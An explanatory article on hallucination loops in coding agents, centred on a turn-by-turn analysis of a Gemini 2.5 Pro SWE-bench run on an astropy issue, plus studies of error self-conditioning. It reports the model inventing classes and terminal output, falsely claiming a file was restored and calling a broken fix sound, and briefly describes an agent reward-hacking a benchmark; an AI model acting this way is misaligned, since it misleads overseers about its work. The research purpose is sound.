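# Hallucination loops in coding agents: invented classes, APIs and terminal output over many turns

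## How a coding agent works and where invention can enter

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many rounds to finish a software task, such as fixing a bug. Examples include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness (or scaffold), executes the commands in this text and returns the results.

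Sometimes the model states something about the code or the result of a command that it never observed, and continues as if it had. Researchers call this a hallucination. If the model builds on the invention in later rounds and explains away the error messages that contradict it, the run has become a hallucination loop. The data company Surge AI documented such a run, in which the model made up a class while working on the astronomy library astropy.

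### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle as OpenAI built it. The harness first puts together the context, which is all the text that the model will read: general instructions, a description of the available tools, the current folder and the user's request. The model reads the context and writes some reasoning, followed either by a final message to the user or by a request to run something, for example `ls`. If the model has asked for a command, the harness executes it and appends the output to the context. This output is the observation. The model then reads the whole context again from the first line, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a message without asking for another command. One round of reasoning, action and observation is a turn. (Bolin uses "turn" for everything that happens between two messages from the user, which can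 include hundreds of commands.)

In Codex, each new context begins with an exact copy of the old one. OpenAI chose this design so that the server can reuse its earlier computation, but it also means that errors stay in the context. Whatever the model wrote in turn 2, right or wrong, is normally still there in turn 30, among the real outputs of the other turns.

Researchers often use a much smaller harness, mini-SWE-agent, from a team at Princeton and Stanford. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), a developer's blog post, reproduces its loop, which starts with an empty list of messages, adds the instructions and the task, and repeats one step until the agent finishes. The agent class is about 100 lines of Python, according to the project's PyPI description, *Nano SWE Agent*. The model's only tool is a bash shell, and the harness adds every step to the end of the message list, so the trajectory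 (the full record of the run) and the context are the same text. Each command runs in a fresh process, so changing folder in one turn has no effect in the next, and a model that assumes otherwise is acting on a false premise.

A toy example shows how the text piles up. Suppose the task is a bug report: the program crashes on invoices dated 29 February.

In turn 1 the model writes that it will look at the date code and issues the command `cat billing/dates.py`. The harness returns the file, which contains a function `next_due` that moves a date forward with `date.replace(year=date.year + 1)`.

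In turn 2 the model writes that `next_due` calls `date.replace`, which raises an error when the new year has no 29 February. It also writes that the project has a helper for such cases, `safe_replace`, in `billing/utils.py`. It then edits `dates.py` to import the helper. The edit succeeds and the command prints nothing.

In turn 3 the model reads everything from the start, writes that `dates.py` now uses the project's own helper, and runs the tests. The harness returns an `ImportError` because Python cannot find `safe_replace` in `billing/utils.py`, a file the model never opened.

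| Text in the context after turn 3 | Author | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| `next_due` calls `date.replace` | Model, turn 2 | Seen in the file that the harness returned |
| `date.replace` fails if the new year has no 29 February | Model, turn 2 | Remembered from training, and true |
| The project keeps `safe_replace` in `billing/utils.py` | Model, turn 2 | Guessed, and false |
| `dates.py` now uses the project's own helper | Model, turn 3 | The guess from turn 2 |
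| `ImportError` for `safe_replace` | Harness, turn 3 | A real observation |

### Seen, remembered and guessed

A belief about code, meaning anything the model assumes in its text or actions, can come from three places. The model may have seen the fact in this session, in a file or output that the harness returned. It may remember the fact from training, as with Python's standard behaviour. Or it may have guessed, filling a gap with whatever would usually be there. The guess in the example looks reasonable because many projects do have a `utils.py` with a date helper.

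In *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 60 papers and report that models are more likely to hallucinate when working with proprietary code and interfaces, because they saw little or nothing of them in training. They also note that many of the scoring schemes developers use to evaluate models reward an answer over an abstention, so models learn to answer.

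The harness labels the text it adds. In Codex, each command has an identifier, and its real output has the same one. These labels distinguish the harness's text from the model's, but they don't show where each claim in the model's reasoning came from. The model may have read a claim in a file, recalled it from a manual, or guessed it to fill a gap, and it writes all three as plain statements in the present tense. When it rereads a claim in the next turn, it can't tell whether the claim came from a file unless it compares it with earlier observations or wrote "I have not checked this" beside it.

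*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the same problem. In its model, the agent cannot see the true state of the environment, sₜ, so it works from a belief state, bₜ. Given a goal g, the agent forms a plan pₜ = Φ(bₜ, g) and turns it into an action aₜ = E(bₜ, pₜ). The environment then moves to a new state with probability T(sₜ, aₜ). The agent therefore plans from its beliefs, but the result of its action depends on the true state. In the toy example, bₜ contains `safe_replace` and sₜ does not.

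The survey's update rule, bₜ₊₁ = L(bₜ, mₜ₊₁, aₜ, rₜ, oₜ₊₁), matters just as much for loops. Here m is the agent's memory, r a reward signal and o the observation. The new belief depends on the old one as well as on the observation that may contradict it, and the formula does not require the new belief to agree with the observation. After the `ImportError`, the model can conclude that the helper does not exist, or it can keep the helper and attribute the error to a wrong import path or a broken installation. For a real coding agent, bₜ is an idealisation, since the context is the only part of it that anyone can read.

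### What counts as a hallucination

For a coding agent, a hallucination is a statement or action that assumes something false about the code, the environment or past events that the agent never observed. A correct guess is not a hallucination, even though the agent produces it in the same way as a wrong one. Neither is a belief that was true when the agent read the file but became false when someone else edited it.

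*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal definition. It first requires a reference world (what is true), a view (which part of it the model could see) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). A truth function then marks each claim in the output as true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In the paper's agent example, a web page has a "Confirm Payment" button, but the agent tries to click a "Submit" button that does not exist. For a coding agent, the reference world would be the repository, the installed packages and the record of the run, and the sensible policy is that a real observation overrides memory.

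If the model in the toy example had typed `year - 1` instead of `year + 1`, that would be a plain bug, not a hallucination, because the code would not refer to anything nonexistent. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) makes a similar distinction by classing a missing library, function or parameter as a hallucination and comparing a syntax error to a grammatical mistake. For agents, *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions, which can also result from poor planning, missing domain knowledge or a history that no longer fits into the context.

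Some definitions of hallucination are broader. Gao and colleagues' catalogue includes a model writing bubble sort when the task required merge sort, and using a slow algorithm where speed mattered. Under the definition above, these are bugs or ignored instructions. The percentage of "hallucinations" in a study depends heavily on the definition used, so two percentages are comparable only if their definitions match.

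It is harder to tell a hallucination from a lie. A liar believes one thing and says another in order to mislead. The definition of hallucination requires neither the knowledge nor the intention, and both are difficult to infer from the text of a trajectory. Liu and colleagues separately classify incentive errors, where a model may register its own uncertainty but training or prompting has pushed it towards confident answers anyway. In the text, such an error can look identical to a false belief. The labels in *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, do not depend on motive. One covers a claim to have performed an action that does not appear in the trace, and another covers a claim of success despite evidence that the task is unfinished. An innocent mistake is a less convincing explanation when the contrary evidence appears in the context a few lines above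 the claim, but the label applies either way.

Reward hacking is another behaviour similar to hallucination. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. The agent reached six times the throughput by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on the fly, without storing anything, and passed every correctness test. It exploited a gap in the requirements and tests, whereas a hallucinating agent adds something, such as an interface that does not exist or a rule nobody asked for that entries older than thirty days should expire. Krentsel and colleagues define hallucination by the fabrication, whether or not the tests pass. The tests accept the result only if they contain the same false assumption or do not check it. In the toy example the import fails at once, but the tests might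 have passed if they had replaced `billing/utils.py` with a stand-in that accepts any function name.

Older work on language models classifies hallucinations by what they conflict with. Liu and colleagues recount that research on summarisation called an output intrinsic if it contradicted the source text and extrinsic if the source could not confirm it, even if it was true. Later surveys use two broader categories, factuality (conflict with the world) and faithfulness (conflict with the input). Calling a function that no version of a library ever had is a factuality error, while stating that a test passed, below output that shows it failing, is a faithfulness error.

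An agent also acts. Its actions are neither true nor false, but they rely on assumptions that can be. Importing `safe_replace`, for example, assumes that `safe_replace` exists. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask whether an action is faithful to the task instructions, the history of the run and the current observations. They count repeating a completed step as unfaithful to the history, though this is closer to forgetting than to inventing. Lin and colleagues locate hallucinations in reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication between agents. Their list is thorough, but it makes the term so broad that it includes many ordinary errors.

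### Four points where invention enters

Most studies of invented code examine the finished code. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), on automated program repair, also looks for invention in the steps before the patch, such as understanding the failure and locating its cause. These earlier steps are more useful to examine in agents, because a false belief can affect many turns before it reaches a file. Such a belief tends to enter at one of four points.

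Invention can enter when a tool result is truncated or empty. Harnesses cut long outputs to save space. A tutorial by the cloud company Vercel recommends showing at most 500 lines of a file, 50 search matches and the last 5,000 characters of a command's output, because errors usually appear at the end. It also tells developers to add a notice wherever output is cut, so the model can request the rest. Without the notice, a model that has read 500 lines of a 900-line file has little indication that 400 more exist and may describe the part it read as if it were the whole file. Empty results are also ambiguous. A common command for replacing text in a file prints nothing whether it succeeds or finds no text to replace.

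A model can accurately remember a library's interface, but from a different version than the one installed. Gao and colleagues give the example of `torch.compile()`, a function in the machine-learning library PyTorch that does not exist before version 2.0. An agent can check whether the function is available by printing the version number or reading the installed source, but only if the model recognizes that it needs to check.

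Invention can enter at a third point, when the model writes output for a command that never ran. A language model can write text that looks like test output as easily as any other text, and how clearly it can be distinguished from real output depends on the harness. According to SWE-bench, releases 1.x of mini-SWE-agent extracted the command from the model's text, while releases 2.x use tool calls, a separate format for requests to the harness. With paired identifiers, as in Codex, a program can check whether a test run the model reports has real output attached, but the model can still write "all tests pass" when no tests ran.

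The last place invention can enter is a summary of earlier work. A model can only read a limited amount of text at once, so when the conversation exceeds a threshold, Codex compacts it by replacing the list of items with a shorter one. In an early version, Bolin writes, the model summarised the conversation and the summary became the new input. The original outputs are then gone from the context, so they can't be used to check a guess that made it into the summary. The current version stores part of the compacted history in encrypted form, which users cannot inspect. mini-SWE-agent only appends to the conversation, which avoids this problem but fills the context sooner. The remedy in either case is to open the file again.

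### SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench

Much of the evidence on these failures comes from two public benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 real GitHub issues from 12 Python projects. As Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, the agent receives the codebase and the text of an issue and has to produce a patch. The patch counts as a solution if it passes the unit tests. Most published results are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues that human annotators screened for clear descriptions and correct tests.

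In SWE-bench's bash-only setting, every model runs inside mini-SWE-agent with only a shell. SWE-bench introduced this setting to compare the models themselves, since a good result on the main leaderboard may be due as much to an elaborate harness as to the model.

Terminal-Bench, which researchers at Stanford and the Laude Institute began in 2025, covers a wider range of command-line tasks, such as compiling old software or configuring a server. Each task has a written instruction, a container to work in and tests that inspect the container at the end. The agent gets no credit for merely claiming success in its last message, but an output file with made-up contents may pass a weak test.

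## The astropy run: an invented class, 39 turns and 693 changed lines

Surge AI ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench in the bash-only setting. Professional programmers then reviewed every failed trajectory. The company's case study follows one issue on which Gemini fell into a hallucination loop, Claude made a similar mistake but recovered, and GPT-5 avoided the mistake.

A complete log of the failed run is public. The model's name does not appear on the page, *SWE-bench Conversation Viewer*, but the messages match Surge AI's quotations from Gemini word for word. The task is astropy__astropy-13453, and the log contains 80 messages, 39 of them from the model. The harness was almost certainly mini-SWE-agent, because the run ends with the same submission command that EvalScope, a toolkit for evaluating models, uses in its copy of mini-SWE-agent's SWE-bench setup.

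### The bug and the two-line fix

Astropy's `write()` method can save a table to many file types and accepts a `formats` argument that controls how numbers appear. A user reported that the argument had no effect on HTML output. In the user's example, 1.23875234858e-24 appeared as 1.24e-24 in a CSV file, as requested, but with all its digits in an HTML table.

The reference fix adds two lines to `write()` in `html.py`. The line `self.data.cols = cols` assigns the table's columns to the object that holds the user's formats, and `self.data._set_col_formats()` applies the formats to those columns. The existing code later turns each column into text by calling `col.info.iter_str_vals()`, which needed no change and is still in Astropy's current source. As Surge AI points out, the task mostly tests whether a model can work out how an existing codebase fits together.

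### Two files with the middle missing

Gemini quickly found the right file, `html.py`, and printed it with `cat` in turn 3. The output was too long for the harness, which returned roughly 5,000 characters from each end and left out the 7,668 in between. A warning at the top began "The output of your last command was too long" and suggested viewing fewer lines with `head`, `tail` or `sed`, using a narrower search pattern, or saving the output to a file and searching there. A marker at the cut gave the number of missing characters.

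The missing part included the first line of the class that writes HTML, which names the class and its parent, and the start of the `write()` method, where both lines of the fix belong. The visible text resumed partway through `write()`, so Gemini could see the code that converts the values but not the name of its class.

In turn 4, Gemini wrote that it had reviewed the file. It said the `Html` class inherits from `core.BaseWriter`, meaning that `Html` gets the methods of a class called `BaseWriter` in `core.py`. It added that `BaseWriter` has a method, `_get_col_str_iters`, that seems to handle formats. None of this was in the text Gemini had received, and neither `BaseWriter` nor the method exists.

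The final diff in the log (the list of all changes to the repository) shows that, in the version Gemini worked on, the real class is `HTML` and it inherits from `core.BaseReader`. The parent is called a "reader" because Astropy uses one class for both reading and writing HTML. The invented `BaseWriter` was close to the real name, though Surge AI calls it "pure fiction". It would also fit well among the parent classes in the visible part of `html.py`, which were `core.BaseInputter`, `core.BaseSplitter` and `core.TableOutputter`. Surge AI credits Gemini with getting the class name right, but Gemini wrote `Html`, which Python and the search command `grep` treat as a different name from `HTML`.

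Gemini had already mentioned an "`Html` writer class" in turn 3, before it opened the file, so the truncation can't explain the whole error. The truncation hid the lines that would have corrected this assumption, and Gemini then also assumed that the class had a parent.

At the end of turn 4, Gemini ran `cat` on `core.py` and got the same warning, this time with 54,876 characters missing, more than 80% of the file. Nearly all the relevant code was in the gap. Surge AI writes that all of it was, but the visible end of the file included the line `writer.data.formats = kwargs['formats']`, which stores the user's formats on the data object that the real fix uses. Gemini did not ask for the rest of either file. It wrote a short test script, `repro.py`, in turn 5 and used it to confirm the bug in turn 6.

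The output in this run began with the kind of notice that Vercel recommends, in plain English and with instructions, but Gemini carried on as if it had read everything. A higher limit might have helped more. `html.py` had 477 lines, so a file-reading tool with Vercel's 500-line limit would have returned all of it, though it would still have cut `core.py`, which is much longer.

### A fix based on invented code

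In turn 7 Gemini wrote out the body of `_get_col_str_iters` as though it were reading it from `core.py`. The invented method called another one, `get_str_vals`, so Gemini wrote that too, with documentation and comments. In one comment, Gemini wrote that a rule was not ideal but was "the historical behavior". In this version, `get_str_vals` takes a column, looks up the user's format for it and returns the formatted values.

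Astropy does have a method called `get_str_vals`, but Gemini made up what it does. Gemini may have remembered the name from training. According to Astropy's reference documentation, the method takes no column as an argument and returns a list of column values, as strings, for each data line. A different method, `str_vals()`, converts the values when Astropy writes a table.

Based on this, Gemini decided to replace `col.info.iter_str_vals()` with `self.data.get_str_vals(col)`. Surge AI notes that the only part of the solution Gemini had really read was the code it wanted to replace, and that code was fine. In turn 4, Gemini had written that `iter_str_vals` handles the formats, which is close to the truth, before deciding that the answer was in `BaseWriter`.

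### Line numbers from a search that never ran

Gemini needed the line number to make the edit. Still in turn 7, it wrote a search command in its reasoning and then wrote the output itself, because nothing in the text format makes a model stop after a command.

In the first invented search, the line was at 365. Gemini then invented a listing of the file with the line at 362 and the edit already in place, although no edit had run. It rejected that listing as wrong, invented another with the line at 364, and confirmed this with an invented printout of line 364 alone. After one more invented listing, Gemini settled on 362, but the line was actually at 440.

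By then the message contained 23 commands. The harness accepts exactly one per turn, so it ran none of them and replied with a request for a correctly formatted message. The reply mentioned the number of commands but not the invented output, which stayed in the context.

In turn 8 Gemini sent the edit alone, with the invented line numbers. It used `sed`, a program that changes lines by number or pattern. The command had three parts, and each went wrong differently:

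- It tried to replace text on line 362, but the text wasn't there, so `sed` changed nothing and gave no error.
- It deleted lines 355 and 356, which were a blank line and `self.data._set_fill_values(cols)`. The second line of the reference fix belongs directly below that call.
- It inserted four new lines near the start of `write()`, about 80 lines above the code they were meant for.

The harness returned an empty output and a success code. In turn 9 the test script failed with an `IndentationError`, which Python raises when a line has the wrong number of leading spaces. Gemini looked at the damage in turn 10, deleted its four lines in turn 11 and checked that the file compiled. It then reported that it had reverted the patch, but the call to `_set_fill_values` was still missing, and Gemini never put it back. Compiling only checks the syntax, so it could not reveal the missing line, but `git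 diff` would have shown it.

Turn 12 printed lines 350 to 370, including `self.data.header.cols = cols`, the line directly above where the first half of the fix belonged. In turn 13 Gemini concluded that this was a different part of the file than it had expected and looked for the `write` method, although the printed lines were already from that method. It searched for the variable name `col_str_iters` with `grep`, the only `grep` in the run that was actually executed. The result gave the correct line numbers, and turn 14 printed the surrounding code.

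Gemini then corrected its line numbers, which had been wrong by dozens of lines. It kept the rest of its account of the code, including the class, its parent and the method, even though all of it came from the same guesses as the line numbers.

### The TypeError and a second invented class

The harness rejected turn 15 because it contained five commands. In turn 16 Gemini made its edit in the right place, and in turn 17 Python ran the new code and stopped with this error:

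`TypeError: get_str_vals() takes 1 positional argument but 2 were given`

When Python calls a method on an object, it passes the object itself as the first argument. The real `get_str_vals` accepts nothing else, so the column Gemini had added was one argument too many. The error contradicted the definition Gemini had written in turn 7.

In turn 18 Gemini repeated that definition and looked for other explanations. It suggested that something had replaced the method while the program was running, that the line numbers in the error report were wrong, or that `self.data` was a different kind of object. The last idea could have helped if Gemini had inspected the object. Instead it invented another class, `HTMLWriter`, which supposedly did the writing for `Html` but had no access to `self.data`. It also wrote a search for `class Html(core.BaseWriter):` and invented a result that placed the class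 at line 218. In the real file, line 218 belongs to a class for reading tables.

By now Gemini was working from the following account of the code:

| What Gemini wrote | First in turn | What the code contains |
|---|---|---|
| A class `Html` writes HTML tables | 3 | `HTML`, which reads and writes them |
| Its parent is `core.BaseWriter` | 4 | Its parent is `core.BaseReader` |
| `_get_col_str_iters` applies the formats | 4 | No such method |
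| `get_str_vals(col)` formats one column | 7 | `get_str_vals()` takes no column |
| The line to change is 362 | 7 | Line 440 in the original file |
| A helper class, `HTMLWriter`, does the writing | 18 | No such class; `HTML.write()` does it |

The harness rejected turn 18 too, this time because it contained nine commands. In turn 19 Gemini dropped the searches and sent only the three edits. Two targeted lines of the invented classes and changed nothing. The third replaced `self.data.get_str_vals` with `data.get_str_vals` throughout the file, and turn 20 ended in a `NameError` because `data` was not defined there.

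Gemini took this error as support for its account. In turn 21 it cited the real line `self.data.header.cols = cols` as a clue that `HTMLWriter` was supposed to have a `data` attribute. To add one, it inserted `self.writer.data = self.data` at line 228, where it had placed the invented `Html.write`.

### Eight more IndentationErrors

Line 228 is in `start_line`, the method that finds the first row of data when astropy reads an HTML table. The inserted line had the wrong indentation for that method, so turn 22 ended in an `IndentationError`. The error report showed the next line, `if soup.td is not None:`, which has nothing to do with writing tables.

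Gemini removed the line in turn 23. In turn 24 it falsely claimed that the file was back in a clean state, then inserted the line again. It added more copies in turns 26, 28 and 30. Each copy pushed the quoted line down by one, so Python reported the error at line 229, then 230, 231 and 232. All four copies are in the final diff.

Gemini blamed `sed`'s handling of indentation. But the edit in turn 16 had also used `sed` to insert several lines, and Python had accepted their indentation. The main difference is that turn 16 used line numbers from a real listing, while the insertions at line 228 were based on a class that Gemini had made up.

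In turn 32, Gemini then wrote a patch file, which describes changes together with the lines around them. The `patch` program looks for those lines before it changes anything, so it effectively compared the invented class with the real file, and it rejected both changes. Gemini treated this as another editing problem and switched to Python scripts.

The scripts in turns 33 and 37 searched for text that the file did not contain, replaced nothing and finished without an error. The script in turn 35 was meant to skip a short block of old code and resume copying the file when it reached the block's last line. An earlier edit had removed that line, so the script skipped almost everything up to the end of the file, which deleted the code that writes the table's rows and the whole `fill_values` method. The test script could not reveal this because Python stopped at line 232 every time, before reaching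 the missing part.

In turn 22 Gemini said it was running the test script "for the final time", but it ran the script seven more times. In turns 26, 28 and 32 it called the logic of its fix sound, and in turn 30 it called its diagnosis correct. But the fix would have failed even with perfect indentation, because it still passed a column to `get_str_vals`.

Gemini gave up in turn 39 and submitted the repository as it was. It wrote that the logic of the fix was clear but the implementation had proven "too difficult in this environment".

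Only 74 of the 693 changed lines are changes to `html.py` itself, 25 added and 49 removed, so the rewrite was smaller than the total suggests. Another 489 lines are a backup copy of `html.py` that `patch` saved automatically, 66 are the failed patch and the record of its rejection, and 64 are the test script and two repair scripts. The total is accurate and leaves out a version setting in `pyproject.toml` that none of Gemini's commands touched.

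### Where one search would have been enough

Gemini could have exposed the false belief with a single command at several points.

Gemini's earliest chance to check was turn 4. Before opening `core.py`, it could have run `grep -n "^class" astropy/io/ascii/html.py`, which lists every class in the file with its parent. The output would have been eight lines, far too short to truncate, and the last would have read `class HTML(core.BaseReader):`. Surge AI recommends a similar check. It accepts that models sometimes have to guess, but suggests that Gemini should have stated its guess that the class inherited from `core.BaseWriter`, then searched for that class to check.

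If Gemini had searched `core.py` for `def get_str_vals` in turn 7, before building a fix on the method, it would have seen that the method doesn't take a column. The same search would have explained the `TypeError` in turn 18.

At turn 18, Gemini came closest to discovering that the class didn't exist. It wrote a search for the exact line that would define the class, but then wrote the output itself. Sent alone, the search would have returned nothing. After the harness rejected the message, Gemini could send one command, and it chose the edit over the search.

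From turn 22 on, printing lines 215 to 235 would have shown that line 228 was in a method for reading tables. Gemini could also have restored the file with `git checkout`. In turn 18 it wrote that it had no clean copy, but the folder was a git repository, and the submission command in its instructions used git.

Gemini never looked at the file after turn 14. In the remaining 25 turns it only edited, ran the test script, sent messages that the harness rejected, and submitted. Its only real observations of the code in that time were the error reports, and it interpreted each one using an account of the code that it had largely made up.

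### Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 on the same issue

Surge AI describes the other two runs only briefly. Claude also invented inheritance relationships between classes. When its code produced runtime errors, it stopped, investigated the code again and eventually found the correct fix. GPT-5 received a truncated file, noted that part of it was missing and read that part before going further. Its first patch was correct.

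The GPT-5 run shows that a truncated file does not have to lead to invention, even on this issue. The Claude run suggests that a model can invent a class without getting stuck in a loop, as long as it treats an error as a reason to question its assumptions. Gemini got such an error in turn 17. According to Surge AI, Gemini responded to each contradiction by changing its assumptions just enough to explain it away, and the log supports this. Gemini changed the line numbers in turn 13, the supposed structure of the classes in turn 18 and the editing tool in turn 32, but it never questioned `BaseWriter` or its version of `get_str_vals`.

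The comparison is less well supported than the account of Gemini's run, because it depends on Surge AI's summaries. The post gives no turn counts for Claude or GPT-5 and doesn't quote their reasoning. Surge AI promised a later post about those two runs but does not seem to have published it.

### How far one run can be trusted

Every step in the Gemini log can be compared with the source code, so the log is strong evidence that a hallucination loop can happen and of how this one developed. It is much weaker evidence of how often loops happen or which models are prone to them.

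Surge AI reports one run per model on one issue. Model output is partly random, so another Gemini run might have started by searching for the class and succeeded, and another GPT-5 run might have failed. The models also differ in general ability. In nilenso's *Reference Tables*, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 142 of 730 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a different benchmark, and GPT-5 solved 265. Given that gap, it would not be surprising for GPT-5 to succeed on an issue where Gemini failed, even if the two were equally prone to loops. Surge AI says the case study is not meant to rank the models.

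Surge AI also calls the case extreme, so it should not be read as a typical failure. The company sells training data, which gives it an interest in the post's argument that post-training can teach models when to guess and when to doubt themselves, but that doesn't change what is in the log.

The post is undated, but it cannot be older than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. All three models are from that year. An index entry for the post, Plushcap's *SWE-Bench Failures*, lists Logan Ritchie as the author but also gives no date.

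Surge AI does not publish how many of the failed runs contained a hallucination loop, though it calls these loops a "particularly revealing pattern" in the failures. It says that its programmers examined every failed run from all three models, and that even the strongest models at the time failed about one issue in three.

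## What happens when a model's own errors stay in its context

In the astropy run, Gemini made one false statement after another, but a single log isn't enough to tell whether the first caused the rest. Gemini may have been weak on this task throughout. To find out whether errors cause further errors, researchers put wrong answers into a model's context, keep everything else the same, and measure how well the model does afterwards.

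### Defending a wrong first answer

Early work looked at errors within a single reply. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes/no questions about whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models began more than 95% of their replies with "yes" or "no", before working through the problem. Checking whether a large number is prime takes more calculation than a model can do before its first word, so that word was often wrong. ChatGPT got 39.9% of the questions right and GPT-4 got 16.6%.

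The models then supported their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4, for example, claimed that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly said that it does not. Overall, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false supporting claims as false in a new session, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Lack of knowledge therefore can't explain most of these claims. The models seem to have made them because the claims fitted the answers already given, an effect the researchers call snowballing.

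Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all errors on the senator questions and most errors on the other questions. But in 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still answered wrong, its reasoning contained a false claim that it could identify as false when asked about it separately.

Both models are old, and their low accuracy is partly due to how the questions were designed. All the questions of one kind had the same correct answer, so a model that leaned towards the other answer would fail most of them. This doesn't affect the finding that models defend errors they can recognise.

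### A running total over 100 turns

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect over many turns with a simple task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

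The researchers scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Otherwise a single slip would make all later answers wrong by definition.

The first experiments tested two families of open models, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion). All except the smallest model in each family were almost perfect in the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and accuracy per turn kept falling as the runs went on.

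Accuracy might decline because the context grows, whatever it contains, or because the model's own wrong totals mislead it. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than in turn 1 even after a history without errors, so context length explains part of the decline. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies increased, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

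Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories that contained errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse as the share of wrong replies in the history rose. This may be because language models learn to write the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

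Models stayed almost perfectly accurate over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Accuracy slipped when they had to carry a total from turn to turn, and slipped further when they also had to look up the numbers. A coding agent similarly has to keep track of what the files contain as it edits them.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in more realistic tasks, using annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). These are rough figures based on annotators' remarks that an agent kept repeating its mistakes, and they can't show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

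### Whether thinking removes the effect

Some models write out long reasoning, known as thinking, before they reply. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 however many of the earlier replies were wrong, even if all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. The models' training rewarded correct results, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The setup also removed old reasoning from the history, so the models approached each turn afresh, and the reasoning the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Gemma3 models that were only instructed to reason step by step still did worse after a history with errors.

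In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present evidence that thinking does not solve the problem. They gave 11 thinking models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, along with one or two incorrect draft solutions, and told the models to check each draft first. Accuracy usually fell by 10–20%, although the strongest models lost less. The table shows some of their results, as percentages of correct answers.

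| Model | Test | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | CRUXEval-I (code reasoning) | 89.2 | 81.0 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | CRUXEval-I | 75.8 | 54.9 | 50.9 |

The AIME set had only 13 problems, so the small losses of GPT-5 and Gemini are weak evidence. Because of cost, the researchers tested these proprietary models only on mathematics, so the results don't show how they would do on code.

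Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tests. GPT-OSS-20B stayed well below its normal accuracy even in replies where it had itself correctly rejected the draft, whereas two Nemotron models recovered and sometimes did better than without a draft. In a number puzzle, the models' new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written from scratch were.

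The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. In Sinha's study, the thinking models' context contained wrong totals without any working, while in Cheng's it contained complete wrong solutions, which give a model much more to imitate. A coding agent is probably closer to Cheng's case, since its own explanations of the code stay in the context.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found a similar effect in programming. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each on 50 contest problems that it had failed on its first try. When the context contained five earlier wrong replies, accuracy on the next attempt was 36% lower on average than without them. The models received no test results or other feedback, so the experiment does not show how they would respond to an error message.

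Nam and colleagues also gave seven small open models multiple-choice science questions. After ten turns with the same wrong answer, at least 75% of each model's mistakes repeated that answer, though the researchers had picked it at random. Models even missed questions they could answer reliably in a clean context.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up on the same Qwen3 models, used a counter that goes up by one each turn. The models kept this simpler count correctly where they had failed to keep Sinha's running total. However, inserting blocks of text into the context damaged the count far more than it damaged the work on the current item, which again suggests that keeping track of earlier turns is the fragile part of the task.

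### The arithmetic of 39 turns

Small error rates add up over long runs. If each turn is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of t correct turns in a row is pᵗ. The astropy run had 39 turns. At 99% reliability per turn, about 68% of runs that long would have no errors (0.99³⁹ ≈ 0.68), compared with about 14% at 95% reliability.

Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find the number of turns H at which the success rate falls to s:

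H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success, the task length H is about 14 turns at 95% reliability per turn, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a minor improvement on a short test, but it makes the achievable task about ten times as long. People often cite the same arithmetic as a reason to doubt that models can do long tasks.

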